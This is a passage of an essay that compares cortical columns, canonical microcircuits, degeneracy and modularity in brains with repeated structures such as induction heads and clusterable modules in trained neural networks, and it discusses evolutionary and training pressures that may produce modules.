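These comparisons have the same weakness as single ablations. They show that an animal can see without a certain kind of column, but animals that have the column might still use it for a job that other animals do with different wiring. A direct test is difficult even in flies. *Strategies for assembling columns and layers in the Drosophila visual system* notes that mutations that disrupt columns often cause other wiring defects.

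Columns could also be a by-product of keeping the connections between neurons short. *Whose cortical column would that be?* (da Costa and Martin, 2010) describes Koulakov and Chklovskii's proposal for why cats have ordered maps of edge angles and rodents don't. If each neuron has to connect equally to neurons of every preferred angle, a random mixture keeps the connections short. If neurons connect more often to others with the same preference, grouping those neurons together keeps the connections shorter. The grouping would then add nothing to what the circuit computes.

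### The canonical microcircuit

Da Costa and Martin agree with Horton and Adams that the cortex has no single anatomical column. The narrowest proposed unit, the minicolumn, is 30 to 50 micrometres wide. But a pyramidal neuron in the upper layers of a cat's visual cortex forms a cluster of connections about 600 micrometres wide around its cell body, covering the area of roughly 140 to 400 minicolumns. They also cite an estimate that 92% of the output terminals within a minicolumn belong to neurons more than 100 micrometres away.

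The canonical microcircuit is a pattern of connections proposed to repeat across the cortex. *Dynamics of neocortical networks* traces this idea to a 1989 study by Douglas, Martin and Whitteridge, who recorded from inside single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. In their diagram, groups of excitatory neurons in the upper and lower layers connect to each other and to inhibitory neurons. The excitatory neurons amplify weak input from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, while the inhibitory neurons limit the activity.

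A simple equation shows how such amplification works. If an input s produces activity r, and the circuit feeds a fraction w of that activity back to itself, then

r = s + wr, so r = s/(1 − w).

With w = 0.8, the activity is five times the input, and with w = 0.9 it is ten times, so a small change in feedback can cause a large change in activity. Without inhibition, activity would grow without limit once w reached 1.

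In *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex* (2004), Douglas and Martin report that the same basic arrangement of excitatory neurons appears wherever researchers have looked for it in the cortex. Other researchers successfully used the circuit found in cat visual cortex to model the frontal eye field, a primate cortical area that helps control eye movements. The proposal of a shared circuit is easier to defend than that of the column, partly because it claims less. Da Costa and Martin say the circuit "is not a 'module'" and has no fixed size or number of neurons, so missing boundaries don't count against it. Haueis and Margulies consider it an open question whether all mammals share the circuit.

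Haueis (2020), in *The Death of the Cortical Column*, replies differently to Horton and Adams. Haueis argues that "column" names several kinds of structure, none of which is the basic unit of the cortex. On this view, researchers should stop using the idea to search for such a unit but can still use it to study particular structures. Horton and Adams reject the search itself and recommend describing each area's circuits separately.

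Neurons in a cortical column respond alike, but that wasn't enough to settle the dispute over whether the cortex consists of repeated units. Induction heads in trained networks also respond alike on repeated text, and that may not be enough to show that they are repeated units either.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

Circuits with different wiring can do the same job. Biologists call this degeneracy. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished it from redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job. The genetic code is degenerate because different three-letter sequences of DNA can specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argued that degeneracy exists at every level of biology, and that it is necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it.

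In these terms, neurons in one layer with the same input weights are redundant. The token-copying and word-copying heads in Llama-2-7b are degenerate on ordinary English words, which either group can copy. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 Small are degenerate only for long matches, because head 5.1 hardly responds to short ones. Induction heads in distant layers are probably degenerate too, since they read different versions of the residual stream. InceptionV1's rotated curve detectors respond to curves at different angles, much as the fly's columns respond to different parts of the visual field, so as a family they are neither redundant nor degenerate.

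Two neuron types in the fly, Pm2a and Pm2b, may be a counterpart to heads 5.1 and 5.5. They look almost the same and each covers the visual field, but they differ consistently in their connections. A wiring diagram can't show whether they can substitute for each other.

Comparing the raw weights of two attention heads can make redundancy look like degeneracy. A head scores an earlier position y from the current position x as (Qx) · (Ky), where Q and K are its query and key weights. Rotating both sets of weights by the same matrix R leaves every score unchanged:

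(RQx) · (RKy) = (Qx) · (Ky).

Two attention heads can have very different weights and still attend in exactly the same way, because applying the same rotation to Q and K changes the weights but not the product QᵀK. Researchers can compare this product to avoid mistaking such heads for different ones.

As with heads 5.1 and 5.5, degeneracy in a finished model doesn't rule out a shared origin, because redundant heads can diverge during training.

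### Modules and copies

A module is a group of parts with many connections to each other and few to the rest of the system. A system can have modules without repeating any of them, as when a brain has separate regions for vision and movement. Repetition can also occur without modules, as in the canonical microcircuit and the diffused redundancy of some vision networks, neither of which has boundaries.

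Gene networks contain a similar kind of repetition. *Book Review*, a summary of a textbook by the biologist Uri Alon, describes a network in *E. coli* with 424 nodes and 519 regulatory connections. The network contains 42 feed-forward loops, whereas a random network would have about 1.7. A loop of three genes can still have many connections to other genes, so a large number of loops doesn't make the network modular.

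Separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions, either. Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained networks made of two modules on pairs of handwritten digits. Whether the digits' sum was odd or even determined which digit the network had to report. Each module could recognise one digit and tell the other module only whether that digit was odd or even. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network actually had, and measured modularity as

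Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p).

With p = 0.1, Q is 0.41, close to its maximum of 0.5. To measure specialisation, they scored each module from 0 to 1 on how strongly it was linked to each digit, then took the difference F between the module's two scores. Specialisation is half the distance between the two modules' values of F. If one module scores 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9, their values of F are 0.8 and −0.8, and the specialisation is 0.8. If both modules score 0.9 on both digits, they are doing the same job and the specialisation is zero.

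Only extreme modularity, with very few connections between modules, guaranteed specialisation. The modules also specialised more when the network had few resources, and they could specialise only when the features of their environment were separable. When connections and resources are less limited, parts that look separate in a wiring diagram may still have overlapping functions.

### Why modules evolve

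Evolution in a computer usually produces tangled networks, so biologists have looked for pressures that favour modules. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W. They alternated between two goals every 20 generations:

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W).

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If X is the only true input, the first goal requires the answer "false" and the second requires "true". Both goals use the same two intermediate results, so a circuit that computes them separately can switch goals by changing only its last step, while one that mixes those computations together may need several changes at once.

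Circuits that evolved under alternating goals became modular, while those that evolved under one fixed goal did not. The circuits with alternating goals also reached a given level of performance much faster, even though their goal kept changing. The goals have to share subproblems, because evolution makes no progress when they are completely unrelated.

A modular circuit for these goals needs two copies of XOR because it uses both results at the same time and they come from different inputs. It would need the second copy even if the goals didn't change. If the second subproblem were (Z AND W), alternating goals could still favour two modules, but the modules would compute different functions.

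Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested another pressure in 2013, a penalty on connections. They evolved small neural networks to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an image and report whether both were present. They selected some populations for performance alone, and others for both performance and a low connection penalty. After 25,000 generations with an unchanging goal, the networks evolved with the penalty were significantly more modular. A connection between the halves adds to the penalty, so it tends to disappear unless it improves performance enough to make up for that.

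The two experiments show that either pressure can produce modules, but not how much each contributed in real organisms. Pressure to limit connections is especially plausible for brains, because long nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals. Goals that share subproblems could favour modules whether or not a system has physical wires.

### Do these pressures act in ordinary training?

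Language-model training includes many tasks that share subproblems, such as recalling a name or closing a bracket. The immediate goal changes with each batch because the text is different, but each batch usually moves the weights only slightly, and the network ends up fitting the average over many batches. Kashtan and Alon's populations had 20 generations to adapt to each goal before it changed. Training a network on one group of tasks for a long period, then on another group that shares its subproblems, would match their experiment more closely.

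Ordinary training has a cost on connections too, but not on their length. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, whereas a brain's wiring cost would be closer to

Σᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons i and j and wᵢⱼ is the strength of their connection. Two connections with a strength of 1 and lengths of 1 and 10 have wiring costs of 1 and 10, but weight decay penalises them equally. Neurons in an ordinary layer have no positions, so training has no reason to put those that work together close to each other. Weight decay might still favour modules by shrinking connections that contribute little.

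In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for modules in trained networks. They divided each network's neurons into clusters, calculated the share of each cluster's total connection weight that goes to other clusters, and added up these shares to get the n-cut. A lower n-cut means the clusters are less connected to each other. With 12 equal clusters and evenly spread connections, about 11/12 of each cluster's weight would go to other clusters, so the n-cut would be about 11.

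Trained networks were typically more clusterable than untrained ones. They were often also more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights, so a few strong weights can't always explain the result. In one comparison on images of clothing, the n-cut, which is lower for more clusterable networks, was roughly 10.6 with ordinary training and as low as 8 with a penalty on squared weights, which acts much like weight decay. It was about 10.3 with dropout, so dropout had little effect on modularity here even though it favors spare copies. The results varied widely between runs, and even at an n-cut of 8, most of the connection weight is between clusters.

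This result suggests that ordinary training creates some modularity, and that a penalty on weights can increase it. It doesn't show what causes the modularity, because the structure of the data could produce clusters even without a penalty. It is also weak evidence about duplicated modules, since the n-cut doesn't measure whether two clusters perform the same function.

### Specialisation without special instructions

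In a comment published with *Branch Specialization*, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes point out that the branches in vision networks specialise without any rules specific to each branch. But many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanisms. Nolan and Hawes suggest that the mechanisms that separate pathways may be especially important for specialisation, as with the two visual streams that help identify and locate objects.

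AlexNet is the best example for their argument because its two branches have the same design. But that design doesn't determine which branch will learn about colour, so the two can swap roles from one training run to the next. In brains, the corresponding pathways are in much the same place in every healthy individual. Separation and experience might be enough to make the pathways specialise, but something else, such as differences in their inputs or in gene activity, must determine which one takes which role.

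Nolan and Hawes also ask whether giving each branch its own kind of neuron and connection rules would improve a network, because neurons in different brain circuits respond differently. They propose building networks with branches organised like pathways in the brain, disrupting particular units, and comparing the effects with those of switching the corresponding neurons on or off in animals.
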